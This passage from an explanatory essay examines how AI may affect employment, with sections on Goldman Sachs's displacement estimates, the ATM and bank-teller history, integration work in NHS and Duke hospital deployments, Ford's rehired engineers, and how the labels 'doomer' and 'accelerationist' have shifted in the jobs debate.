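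Autor argues that expertise earns high pay if it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the typical controller earned $132,250 and the typical guard $33,380, because few people can do a controller's job. Technology can destroy the value of expertise, as navigation apps did for London taxi drivers who had memorised the city's streets. It can also create expertise, as radar and radio did for controllers.

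Autor thinks AI could help people with moderate training do work now reserved for an elite. His example is the American nurse practitioner, a nurse with an extra degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. New training programmes and changes in the law made that possible, with help from electronic medical records. Autor presents this use of AI as something good choices could bring about, and says explicitly that he is not forecasting it. His argument also depends on AI remaining a tool that works best when trained people use it.

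The economist Neil Thompson, who has worked with Autor on this question, adds that the number of jobs in an occupation can rise while pay falls, or the reverse. In an interview for Goldman Sachs in June 2026, Thompson said that satellite navigation automated the most expert part of taxi driving, so many more people could do the job and pay fell. Spell-checkers automated the least expert part of proofreading, so fewer people could do the remaining work, and those who could earned more.

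### Bank tellers and cash machines

Optimists often cite bank tellers, because cash machines automated much of their work without causing a collapse in their numbers. The economist James Bessen gave the standard account in *Toil and Technology* (2015). Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed to run an average urban branch in the United States fell from 20 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more urban branches. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling services and dealing with customers.

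Under the Jevons condition, with 13 tellers doing the work of 20, banks needed 54% more branches to keep every job. An increase of 43% would leave about 7% fewer tellers in those areas, although the national total did not fall while cash machines spread. During this period, lawmakers also loosened limits on where banks could open branches, so cash machines were not the only reason for the expansion.

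Mobile banking later let customers do most of their banking without a branch, and banks began closing them. The number of American tellers fell from roughly 600,000 in the late 2000s to roughly 350,000 by the early 2020s, according to official counts. Cash machines had taken over only part of the teller's job, so opening more branches still created work for tellers. Phones reduced the need for branches themselves, so making branches cheaper to run could no longer protect those jobs.

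Adam Schickling, chief economist at the investment firm Vanguard, applies the same history to AI, which he thinks is still closer to the cash-machine phase than to the mobile-banking phase (Schickling 2026, *Vanguard Chief Economist*). That would explain why employment has held up so far. But teller numbers also held up for decades before they fell, so stable employment now is poor evidence about the next phase.

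### How Goldman Sachs arrives at half a percentage point

*How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), by the Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, gives the best-known estimate of a large but temporary disruption. They estimated that AI would displace 6 to 7% of American workers, or 3 to 14% under other assumptions, but expected unemployment to rise by only about half a percentage point.

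These figures differ mostly because one counts everyone who loses a job over the whole period, while the other counts only those out of work at any one time. If 6.5% of workers lose their jobs over ten years, that is an average of 0.65% a year. If each is then out of work for nine months, about 0.5% of workers are unemployed for this reason at any one time.

Briggs and Dong used the effects of past technologies to estimate how AI will affect unemployment. They expect AI to raise labour productivity by 15% once firms have fully adopted it. In the past, each 1% productivity gain from technology raised unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, and the effect disappeared within two years. Spread evenly over ten years, a 15% gain is 1.5% a year, which would raise unemployment by about 0.45 points (1.5 × 0.3).

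The result is small because the gains arrive slowly and displaced people find new work quickly. If the whole 15% gain came at once, unemployment would rise by 4.5 points at the same ratio. It would also rise by that much over ten years of gradual adoption if the effect of each year's gain never faded.

Goldman's own estimates vary widely with these assumptions. *Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, reports that Goldman's central estimate in January 2026 was a rise of a little over half a point. The estimate was about 1.2 points if adoption was faster or if AI displaced more workers than past technologies did, and about 2.4 points in a combined worst case. AEI notes that these estimates concern AI that automates particular tasks within firms, not artificial general intelligence.

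By June 2026, Briggs had raised the estimate of displaced workers to about 9%, or 15 million people, mainly because the method had changed. According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*, Goldman now counts workers as they lose their jobs, whereas it previously counted people who were unemployed at a given time. Each 1% gain in productivity adds 0.5 to 0.6 points to job losses, so a 15% gain at the higher rate gives 9%. Briggs still expected unemployment to rise by less than one point in any year. The American economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million, and Briggs argues that creating jobs 5% faster would be enough to replace those lost. That would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over the decade.

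Goldman's later research casts doubt on the assumption of an even pace. In October, Briggs found that firms have tended to automate during downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The share of Americans in routine jobs fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover after each one. If AI follows this pattern, many of the 15 million would lose their jobs when few employers were hiring. According to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Goldman did not forecast a recession for 2027 and expected one more year of low hiring and few layoffs before AI had a larger effect.

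### Whether the new work goes to people, and soon enough

George's lump-of-labour charge does not answer Korinek, who accepts that new work may appear but expects machines to do it. George agrees that the price of cognition is collapsing, and the Jevons argument implies that the economy will therefore use much more of it. But if AI supplies that cognition, AI plays the role of coal, and its use can soar without any extra hiring. Cheap fossil fuels, George's own example, made plastics possible but also put whalers and woodcutters out of business.

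The optimists' best answer is that people will keep an advantage in some work. Imas expects customers to go on wanting a human in many services. Thompson argues that AI can attempt almost anything but is rarely right every time, which makes it better suited to helping people than to running unattended. Goldman expects higher unemployment to be temporary only while people keep an advantage in parts of production. These arguments are reasonable for AI as it is now but weaker as predictions about AI that makes far fewer mistakes. Even then, customers might still prefer a person.

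Even if new work goes to people, it could come too late for those who need it. Autor acknowledges that no economic law makes job creation match automation, and that displaced workers are unlikely to have the skills that become newly valuable. In early industrial Britain, working-class living standards took five decades to start rising. Acemoglu told Goldman that job creation in the United States has mostly fallen short of job destruction since the late 1970s, and that employment among men without a college degree has dropped considerably. He expects AI to cause limited net job losses within five years, and larger ones over 10 to 15 years if developers keep investing mainly in replacing workers.

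George's evidence does not show whether former travel agents found other work. Travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, and the average pay of those who remain has risen from 87% to 99% of the private-sector average. George says the others found work elsewhere, citing the share of Americans in work, which is about the same as in 2000 after adjusting for age. But that share is for the whole population, not former travel agents.

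Using surveys that follow displaced workers, the Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei found that people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. Workers displaced by earlier technologies had slower earnings growth for years, though those who were younger, college-educated or urban lost about half as much over ten years as the others. Most of these people eventually find work, as the optimists say, but many never recover the pay they lost.

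Optimists also have a partial answer on timing. Autor argues that ageing rich countries will run out of workers before they run out of jobs. Thompson compares AI to a rising tide that workers can see coming, rather than a wave that hits without warning. George supports retraining and accepts that some transitions will be painful. A shortage of workers would make new jobs easier to find, but a redundant bookkeeper may not be able or willing to become a nurse or an electrician.

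Klein thinks mass unemployment is unlikely and worries most about moderate job losses. He suggests that losing 8 million jobs could be harder to handle than losing 80 million, because the larger loss would force governments to act, as the pandemic did. By the estimates Klein cites, competition from China eliminated about 2 million US jobs and devastated some communities, which received very little help. If unemployment merely tripled among marketers or truck drivers, Klein expects politicians to offer some retraining and a few months of benefits, then largely ignore them. The 15 million displaced workers in Goldman's estimate, spread over ten years, could easily be neglected in the same way.

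## The case that fitting AI into organisations creates lasting jobs

People who expect AI to create new kinds of jobs often struggle to name them. One kind that already exists is integration work, in which people fit AI into an organisation by connecting data, redesigning procedures, checking output, training staff and maintaining the system. Tawil expects "a large new layer of human work" of this kind in the short term, and notes that the spread of business computing supported software companies such as Oracle and SAP and service companies such as Accenture and Infosys. Integration work is an example of the reinstatement effect, so if there is enough of it and it lasts, it could offset some of the jobs lost to AI.

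### What the work consists of

For example, in July 2023 the National Health Service (NHS) in England launched a £21 million programme to bring AI for reading chest X-rays and CT scans into 66 NHS trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed the programme through interviews, documents, and visits to meetings and training sessions.

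Regional groups of trusts chose the software. Each group set up a panel of radiologists, IT specialists and other staff to compare four to nine bids. Some members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Losing suppliers then disputed decisions, sometimes with legal challenges. The NHS had expected to agree contracts by November 2023, but the three groups that Ramsay and colleagues studied most closely signed theirs in March, May and September 2024.

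Next, staff had to connect the software to the systems that store scans and radiology records. These systems differed between trusts, so staff often had to repeat the work in each one. Each trust also had its own forms and committees for approving patient safety and data protection. Project teams tested the tools on old scans, ran them in "shadow mode" before they went live, and updated their written procedures. In most groups, a few clinicians learned to use the software and then trained their colleagues. The software was in use at 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and at 43 by June 2025.

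Because of the delays, Ramsay and colleagues could not study routine use. A more recent case at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina covers that stage. Duke built its own tool, Scout, which answers questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scout cut the time a task took by 37.6% in a trial in late 2025. A security review and other approvals took the first four months of 2026. In July, Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts. Users first had to take a course of about 11 minutes, and 1,768 people started using the tool within 29 days. Training them took about 324 hours in total, or roughly two months of one person's work.

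Duke also had to manage the running costs. Searching a patient's entire record cost a median of $1.51 per task, compared with $0.13 for a search of the last 30 days, and Duke replaced the unlimited search with one covering two years. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) recommends that hospitals also monitor whether accuracy drifts after launch, how often doctors override the system, and what changes when a new version or a new medical guideline comes out. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes such monitoring in use, with engineers fixing the problems they find, then testing the fixes in controlled experiments.

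Much of this work does not create new jobs. Dedicated project managers made an important difference in the NHS programme, but in trusts without them, healthcare staff arranged meetings and approvals on top of their ordinary duties.

### Why integration is local and slow

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect the work of fitting AI into organisations to spread its economic effects over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and making the changes that people and organisations need to benefit. A better model speeds up invention, but companies still have to work out for themselves how to use it.

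Some faults in AI tools appear only in use. Epic, which sells software for hospital records, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant the doctor already suspected sepsis.

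Organisations also depend on tacit knowledge, which experienced staff have but nobody has written down. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers will have to learn it industry by industry, and sometimes company by company, partly because companies may not want to share sensitive data. Older software adds to the work, since a large company may keep its data in dozens of incompatible programs. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI, notes that hospitals more often struggle with tasks such as connecting the model to existing records and getting regulatory approval than with the model's accuracy, which is rarely the obstacle.

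The law also creates work, because licensing rules in medicine, law and finance restrict what AI may do, and it is often unclear who is liable for its mistakes. Tawil points out that even a system that is right 99% of the time may need a person to check everything it produces.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical precedent is electricity. In older factories, one large steam engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Many owners simply replaced the engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor, as Antoine Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* explains in a summary of work by the economic historian Paul David. Owners could then remove the overhead shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order the work required. They also had to change how they hired,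 trained and supervised people. The benefits did not show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk, Narayanan compares the idea of AI as a "drop-in replacement" for workers to those early electric motors. He thinks the similar reorganisation of work has barely begun, even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early. The NHS programme fits the comparison fairly well, because radiologists had to assess each scan themselves before looking at the AI's assessment, which left most of the old procedure in place.

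Electrification is stronger evidence that AI adoption will be slow than that adoption will create lasting jobs. Redesigning a factory took a lot of work, but the owner did not have to repeat it every year. AI is also spreading faster than electricity did. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, reports that people have taken up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that using a tool now and then is much easier than reorganising work around it. But the last step can happen quickly. Twice as many people started using Scout in the month after the general launch as in the ten months before.

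Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They compare this to modern factories, where many people monitor production lines, program robots and deal with breakdowns instead of making things by hand. Even if integrating AI created no jobs, slow adoption would help workers by giving them more time to move to other work.

That prediction covers the work people will do, but not how many people employers will need. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every AI decision, because that would cancel out much of the benefit. They prefer audits, alarms that call for human help, automatic shut-offs, and simple AI systems that watch over more capable ones. These let a few people supervise a lot of work. Controlling AI could become most of an accountant's job while the number of accountants falls.

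### Set-up ends, upkeep continues

How long integration work lasts depends on how much of it is upkeep rather than set-up. Set-up, which includes buying the system, connecting it and training the first users, ends with the rollout. Upkeep, which includes monitoring, repairs and routine checks, continues for as long as the system is in use.

Suppose an organisation installs 20 AI systems a year for five years. Each takes 10 person-months to set up and, from the following year, 1 person-month a year to maintain. Set-up therefore takes 200 person-months a year. After the fifth year the set-up work ends, and maintaining the 100 systems takes 100 person-months a year.

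If the AI changes so much that staff must rebuild every system every two years, they rebuild an average of 50 systems a year. This takes 500 person-months a year, on top of the 100 for upkeep.

| | Set-up and rebuilding, person-months a year | Upkeep, person-months a year | Total | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 17 |
| Year 5, without rebuilding | 200 | 80 | 280 | 23 |
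| After the rollout, without rebuilding | 0 | 100 | 100 | 8 |
| After the rollout, rebuilding every two years | 500 | 100 | 600 | 50 |

In general, if there are N systems, each takes c person-months to build or rebuild and m person-months a year to maintain, and staff rebuild each one every T years, the yearly work after the rollout is

N × (c/T + m).

With the numbers above, this is 100 × (10/2 + 1) = 600. Without rebuilding, the term c/T disappears.

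Integration work therefore lasts longest if AI keeps improving, because improvement gives organisations a reason to rebuild. But improvement also keeps displacing other jobs, so anyone who expects a lasting boom in integration work should usually expect those losses to continue. If AI stopped improving, displacement would be closer to one-off automation, but most of the integration jobs would go as well. Some could remain if suppliers withdrew old models and forced customers to rebuild around replacements that weren't much better.

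Costs also limit how many of the lost jobs integration work can replace. With each system rebuilt every two years, integration takes 6 person-months per system a year, or half a full-time job. If integration specialists earn twice as much as the workers whose tasks AI takes over, that half job costs as much as one such worker. A system therefore has to save more than one worker's pay to cover both the specialists and the AI. An employer who installed all 100 systems purely to save on labour would cut more than 100 jobs and create 50.

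This limit does not apply to employers who want better results or more output instead of a smaller wage bill. A hospital may buy AI to catch more cancers, or a company may use it to offer something new, and integration can then add jobs without removing any. But where the purpose is to save on labour, integration work alone can't replace all the jobs lost. The rest would have to come from the productivity effect or from other new tasks.

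### Whether AI can do the integration itself

Better AI might also reduce the human work each rebuild takes. Rebuilding twice as often creates no extra work if each rebuild takes half as much work. If AI cut the work per rebuild from 10 person-months to 2, the total in the example would fall from 600 to 200 person-months a year, even with a rebuild every two years.

Common technical standards could have a similar effect. In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) connected an AI model to patient records at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI to other software. They had to build the connecting tools themselves, but the model then consistently chose the right ones. Its results were nearly perfect on simple tasks and weaker on complex ones. Once built, such connections should make it easier for a hospital to swap one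 model for another.

AI already does some of the work that follows a launch. To find out what people used Scout for, a physician at Duke led the development of categories, using 500 sampled requests and a further sample for review. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then applied the categories to all 46,485 different requests. People still decided on the categories and checked a sample, but they did not have to read every request.

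Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, expect AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, to take over much of the coordination that now protects jobs. They imagine bookkeeping agents that do the monthly accounts 80% as well as a person, with one human reviewer catching the errors of fifty agents. An employer would then have good reason to replace its bookkeepers with a small team that handles exceptions. They also identify 17 new kinds of occupation, mostly in working with AI, governing it and running it in particular industries. The job risks and the reviewer ratio are based on assumptions, not observed workplaces.

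Narayanan is more confident that people will keep this work. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineering to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and integration into customers' systems. If AI made the coding ten times faster and changed nothing else, the whole job would take 70% as long as before. He expects people to spend less time building systems and more time evaluating them, because AI's reliability has improved much more slowly than its accuracy.

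*No, AI won't take all the jobs. Here's why*, a Freethink essay by Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI start-up, describes how the programmer Victor Taelin wrote a detailed plan for a piece of software and had a working prototype about three days later. AI wrote at least 99% of the code, and Taelin spent most of the time playing games, but he had to step in every 30 minutes to keep it going. Jeffries takes this as a sign that AI will create jobs tending machines, as cars created jobs for mechanics. But the anecdote also supports the other side, because a programmer who is free for most of the day could tend several projects at once, and far more if AI needed help only every five hours.

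So far, AI seems to reduce the human work in each project without removing the need for someone who understands the organisation and can answer for the result. This suggests that some integration jobs will last, but probably fewer per system than today's deployments need.

### How many jobs there are so far

The most widely repeated count comes from LinkedIn. The website Human Progress carries a report that AI "created 640,000 jobs" in the United States between 2023 and 2025. CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says* gives the figure as 639,000 and describes it as a count of AI-related job postings. LinkedIn's *Building a Future of Work That Works* (2026) reports at least 1.3 million "job opportunities" over two years.

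A job posting does not always mean a new job. The employer may never fill it, may use it to replace someone who has left, or may be giving an existing job a more fashionable title. Many of the people hired work for AI companies, and some of them help train AI to take on more tasks, which is closer to causing displacement than to offsetting it.

About 75,000 of the 639,000 postings, or 12%, were for AI engineers. They fit AI into businesses but also build AI products, and the technology industry hires more of them than any other industry. The figures CBS News reports do not separately count the engineers whom AI companies send to work inside a customer's organisation, often called forward-deployed engineers. The number of these engineers would be a better measure of demand for integration work.

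Even if all 639,000 postings were new jobs, they would amount to only 213,000 a year over three years. Goldman Sachs's estimate of 15 million displaced workers over a decade comes to 1.5 million a year, about seven times as many. LinkedIn (2025) put AI engineering talent at only 0.8% of its American members.

LinkedIn's count also leaves out the construction of data centres. Goldman Sachs credits this work with 200,000 jobs since 2022, according to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), though many of these are temporary. The count would also miss integration work that existing staff do under their old job titles, as in the NHS. Wallstreetcn reports that headcount grew by 10.2% at firms that spend heavily on AI, but that figure does not show how many of the new employees do integration work.

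### Ford's engineers, and who can get the new jobs

Ford is a popular example of a company that needed people to make automation work. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* that the carmaker hired about 350 veteran engineers over three years. They train younger engineers, reprogram AI tools that were not working well, and review designs every week to find faults before production. Ford also uses AI with more than 1,000 cameras to inspect parts in 33 plants.

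Charles Poon, a Ford vice-president, said the company had "mistakenly" thought that introducing AI and adjusting its design requirements would produce a high-quality product, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*. In June 2026 Ford came first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality, up from tenth a year earlier. Ford credits both its workers and its AI tools, but the ranking doesn't show how much each contributed.

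It is unclear how many of the 350 jobs are net additions. GoAuto writes that Ford "brought back, hired or promoted" the engineers. A promotion adds a job only if someone fills the old position, and Rogelberg notes that some of the engineers came from Ford's suppliers, who may have had to replace them. Some of the work is also more like set-up than upkeep. Every new car needs a design review, but Ford may need fewer people with the engineers' knowledge once the engineers have built it into the AI tools.

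Few displaced workers could take these jobs. Ford wanted people with decades of experience in designing cars, and the NHS needed radiologists, IT managers and safety specialists. Jeffries argues that the best people to check AI's work are those who used to do it, and a good bookkeeper could check automated accounts. But an employer that had ten bookkeepers may need only one to do the checking.

Some AI-related work is open to people with less training, and postings range from strategy roles to hourly work. The wider job market has been difficult for young people. LinkedIn found that entry-level hiring in the United States was 6% lower between December 2025 and February 2026 than a year earlier.

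Retraining would help only some workers. Tawil cites research on a large American retraining programme whose benefits faded, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete. Technical and health courses tend to raise pay more than courses in sales or services, but technical occupations are also among the most exposed to AI. Someone who retrains to connect AI systems may find that the next generation of systems needs much less of that work.

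## How the words "doomer" and "accelerationist" have been used about jobs

David George of Andreessen Horowitz calls people who expect lasting unemployment "doomers". In the AI debate, the word originally referred to people who fear that AI will end humanity, and many speakers still use it that way. The meaning of "accelerationist" has changed even more. Left-wing writers who wanted machines to do as much work as possible used the word years before technology investors, who mostly say that AI will create jobs.

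### How "doomer" came to cover unemployment

In 2023 the word "doomer" had little to do with jobs, and people brought up job losses as something doomers were neglecting. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a post from that year on the discussion site LessWrong, uses "doomers" for experts who worry most about AI ending the world, such as the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The post discusses a public debate in which the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI threatens humanity's survival. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist on the opposing side, answered that immediate risks such as disinformation and job losses mattered more.

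By June 2025, "doomer" was also used for people who predicted job losses. Amodei had just forecast 10 to 20% unemployment, and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, rejected the forecast at an Amazon conference in Washington. Struyk reports in *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears* that Sacks criticised a "doomer cult" for supporting restrictive regulation, underestimating economic growth and overestimating job losses. These criticisms did not mention extinction. The word's use may have spread because Amodei had warned about both extinction and job losses, so opponents could use one name for everything he said.

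Sacks also accused the cult of contradicting itself. According to Human Resources Director's *White House AI czar downplays AI’s impact on employment*, he argued that anyone who thinks AI is a profound technology should expect it to have a big effect on GDP. He thought growth could reach 4 or 5% a year. But Amodei had described a future with 10% growth and a fifth of people out of work, so the objection does not apply to him. If the label depends on expecting job losses, it also fits too many people. Struyk cites a Pew survey in which nearly two-thirds of American adults thought AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades.

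Two months later, in August 2025, Sacks explicitly linked the two fears in a post described in Lichtenberg (2025), *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote. One such narrative was that a single AI would rapidly improve itself and leave humanity behind. Sacks replied that the leading models performed about equally well and kept overtaking one another. He added that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself", because people still had to give the models context, prompt them heavily and check what they produced.

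A reasonable argument for treating these fears together is that Korinek's "nothing to switch to" and most stories about AI taking over both assume systems that no longer need human direction, so neither prediction comes true if AI never gets that far. But employers can cut jobs with much weaker AI. A firm that dismisses nine bookkeepers and keeps one reviewer to check automated accounts is using the kind of AI Sacks described, which needs a person to verify its output.

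The meaning of "doomer" has not moved steadily in one direction since then. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. This time he meant organisations concerned with extinction, and the wealthy donors who had given them more than $1 billion. He cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the charitable movement behind much of this funding, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, not extinction. If so, campaigns about extinction explain the distrust poorly.

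Jensen Huang of Nvidia also used "doomer" in its older sense in January 2026. Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of* (2026) quotes him complaining about a "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative", and about chief executives who ask governments for regulation. The quoted remarks do not mention jobs. That same month, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) defined the "doomer mindset" much more loosely, as the view that unconstrained AI will do humanity more harm than good and might cause society to collapse. Someone who expects mass unemployment could easily fit that description without fearing extinction.

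Journalists sometimes add the label themselves. In May 2026 Huang called the prediction that AI would eliminate half of entry-level office jobs "ridiculous", and suggested that some fellow chief executives had developed a "God complex". Moneywise's headline, *Jensen Huang calls AI doomers' 50% job-loss prediction 'ridiculous'*, attributes the prediction to "AI doomers", but Huang does not use the word in the remarks the article quotes.

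That month, George published an essay in a16z, Andreessen Horowitz's newsletter, in which "doomers" are people who believe that AI will make human labour worthless. The essay does not discuss extinction, and when George calls AI "an existential threat", he means a threat to particular jobs.

Some critics of the industry have also broadened the terms. *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), an essay in the socialist magazine Jacobin, counts "extreme labor market disruption" among AI's existential risks. Others distrust the people making the predictions. Dunham (2026), in *What AI 'doom trolling' means for workforce planning*, points out that companies forecasting workforce upheaval also sell the tools that would cause it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws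 attention away from data centres and military AI while executives get rich.

In a July 2025 interview, Amodei expressed anger at people who called him a doomer, according to Fortune (2025). He has repeatedly said that AI could do enormous good, including curing cancer, and he runs a company that develops it, though neither fact affects whether his unemployment forecast is right.

### From "full automation" to faster AI

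The critic Benjamin Noys popularised "accelerationism" around 2010 as a criticism of thinkers who wanted to push capitalism further in order to get beyond it. One influence was the British philosopher Nick Land, who in the 1990s celebrated technology and markets escaping human control. White supremacists who hope to bring on social collapse through violence have also adopted the word, but their use of it is unrelated to AI and work.

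Left-wing accelerationism is directly about jobs. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published an accelerationist manifesto in 2013, and two years later their book *Inventing the Future* called for full automation, a shorter working week and a basic income. They wanted machines to do as much work as possible so that people would no longer depend on wages. They would see job loss as a success if governments gave people another source of income.

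A different group adopted the word in 2022, when technologists on social media began calling themselves "effective accelerationists" ("e/acc"). They wanted faster technological progress and opposed attempts to slow AI down. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, George's colleague and a co-founder of the firm, endorsed accelerationism in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, arguing that technology raises wages by making workers more productive. He expects more paid work, unlike Srnicek and Williams, who wanted to end most of it. As Tawil notes, Andreessen has also written that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will".

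Critics today make two opposite accusations against people who want faster AI. One is that they deny job losses that are already happening. TechRadar reports that the director of the White House National Economic Council saw "no sign in the data" that AI was causing people to lose their jobs, and responds with a list of technology companies that had cut staff while spending heavily on AI. But the director was talking about national data at the time, so those layoffs contradict him only if they are large enough to show up in that data. Anthropic's head of economics reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. People can accept that conclusion and still expect large job losses later.

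The other accusation is that accelerationists want to replace everyone. Some people do say this openly, such as the founders of Mechanize, a start-up launched in 2025, who named the full automation of the economy as their goal. A few go much further. In an interview presented by Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls someone at a conference who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge in the future. Sun did not think this belief was common inside AI companies. Wanting AI to take humanity's place is also very different from wanting it to do everyone's job. Srnicek and Williams, for example, imagined full automation as benefiting people.

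Both accusations are fair to some of the people they target, but they should not be combined into a single accelerationist position. Many supporters of faster AI fit neither. Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025) describes leading figures on the pro-Trump right who wanted the United States to dominate AI but also feared that the technology would destroy millions of jobs. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, warned on his podcast of "mass unemployment", especially among people under 30.

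### Other ways of dividing the debate

The LessWrong post proposes three groups instead of two. Its doomers fear the end of the world, its "boosters" fear that regulation will prevent AI from saving it, and its "realists" worry about what powerful people and companies will do with AI. On most questions, two of the groups unite against the third:

- Doomers and realists agree that AI poses serious risks.
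- Realists and boosters agree that extinction should not be a major concern now.
- Doomers and boosters agree that AI is progressing very quickly.

This explains some otherwise puzzling alliances. Mitchell's partner in the 2023 debate was Yann LeCun, a booster who thought engineers could solve AI's problems. He and Mitchell opposed the doomers for different reasons. Readers of the post soon pointed out that it had no category for people such as Altman and Amodei, who publicly worried about extinction while building AI as fast as they could. The author agreed and suggested that it might be better to classify positions than people.

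The division into three groups has another weakness when applied to the jobs debate. It assigns concern about job loss to the realists, who are also supposed to doubt that AI is advancing quickly. Someone who expects mass unemployment because AI is advancing quickly doesn't fit any of the groups.

In an April 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil avoids that problem by classifying people only by what they expect to happen to work. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about a decade. The "patient" expect AI to displace and assist workers over several decades or longer, because it is unreliable and organisations change slowly. The "excited" expect it to create more opportunities for workers than it eliminates. Tawil traces their disagreement to differing views on how fast AI will improve and spread, and how quickly it will create new work.

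Classified this way, the alarmed include several people who wouldn't usually be called doomers, such as Gina Raimondo, a former US secretary of commerce. The group also includes Senator Bernie Sanders' office, whose report warned that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years.

The groups still combine very different views. The patient include Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI could eventually transform the economy, and the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who say it will not even make people's jobs easier. Among the excited, Andreessen is certain that technology will never destroy jobs, while Autor describes a good outcome that he says he is not forecasting. Tawil accepts that the three views can overlap or come true in sequence. The patient could be right for some years while adoption is slow, and then a research breakthrough could suddenly prove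 the alarmed or the excited right.

Three invented people show how much the choice of categories matters. Ana and Carla both expect AI to take most office jobs within ten years. Ana thinks human extinction from AI is science fiction, while Carla wants the job losses to come sooner so that people can live on a basic income. Ben fears that AI will eventually wipe out humanity, but expects jobs to change slowly before then.

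| | Popular label | Three-sided account | Carnegie groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Doomer | No clear place | Alarmed |
| Ben | Doomer | Doomer | Patient |
| Carla | Accelerationist | Booster | Alarmed |

The popular labels group Ana with Ben, who disagrees with her about jobs, and place her opposite Carla, who agrees with her. The labels are still useful, because Ana and Ben both expect AI to do serious harm and may both support slowing it down, while Carla will not. But for a question about future unemployment, the last column is the relevant one, even though "alarmed" doesn't suit Carla, who is looking forward to the job losses.

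People with opposite labels can also share an assumption about what AI does. In Noahpinion's *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?*, written around the time OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, Noah Smith separates the debate about extinction from the one about jobs and writes that AI's biggest boosters and biggest critics both see it as a "human remover". They disagree about how society should respond, for example by slowing AI down or paying everyone a basic income. Engineers and founders constantly told Smith about replacing people, and he could not recall any of them mentioning new jobs that AI might create. Many defined artificial general intelligence as a system that could replace most white-collar workers one for one.

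Smith thinks this happens because people can picture a task they already do much more easily than one that does not exist yet. He worries that companies therefore overlook more profitable uses of AI. He bases his observation on conversations in one industry, and it does not fit the market optimists of 2026 well, since George and Huang often talk about new work. It does describe Ana and Carla, who would both be wrong if AI mainly helped people do more.

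### The softer tone of 2026

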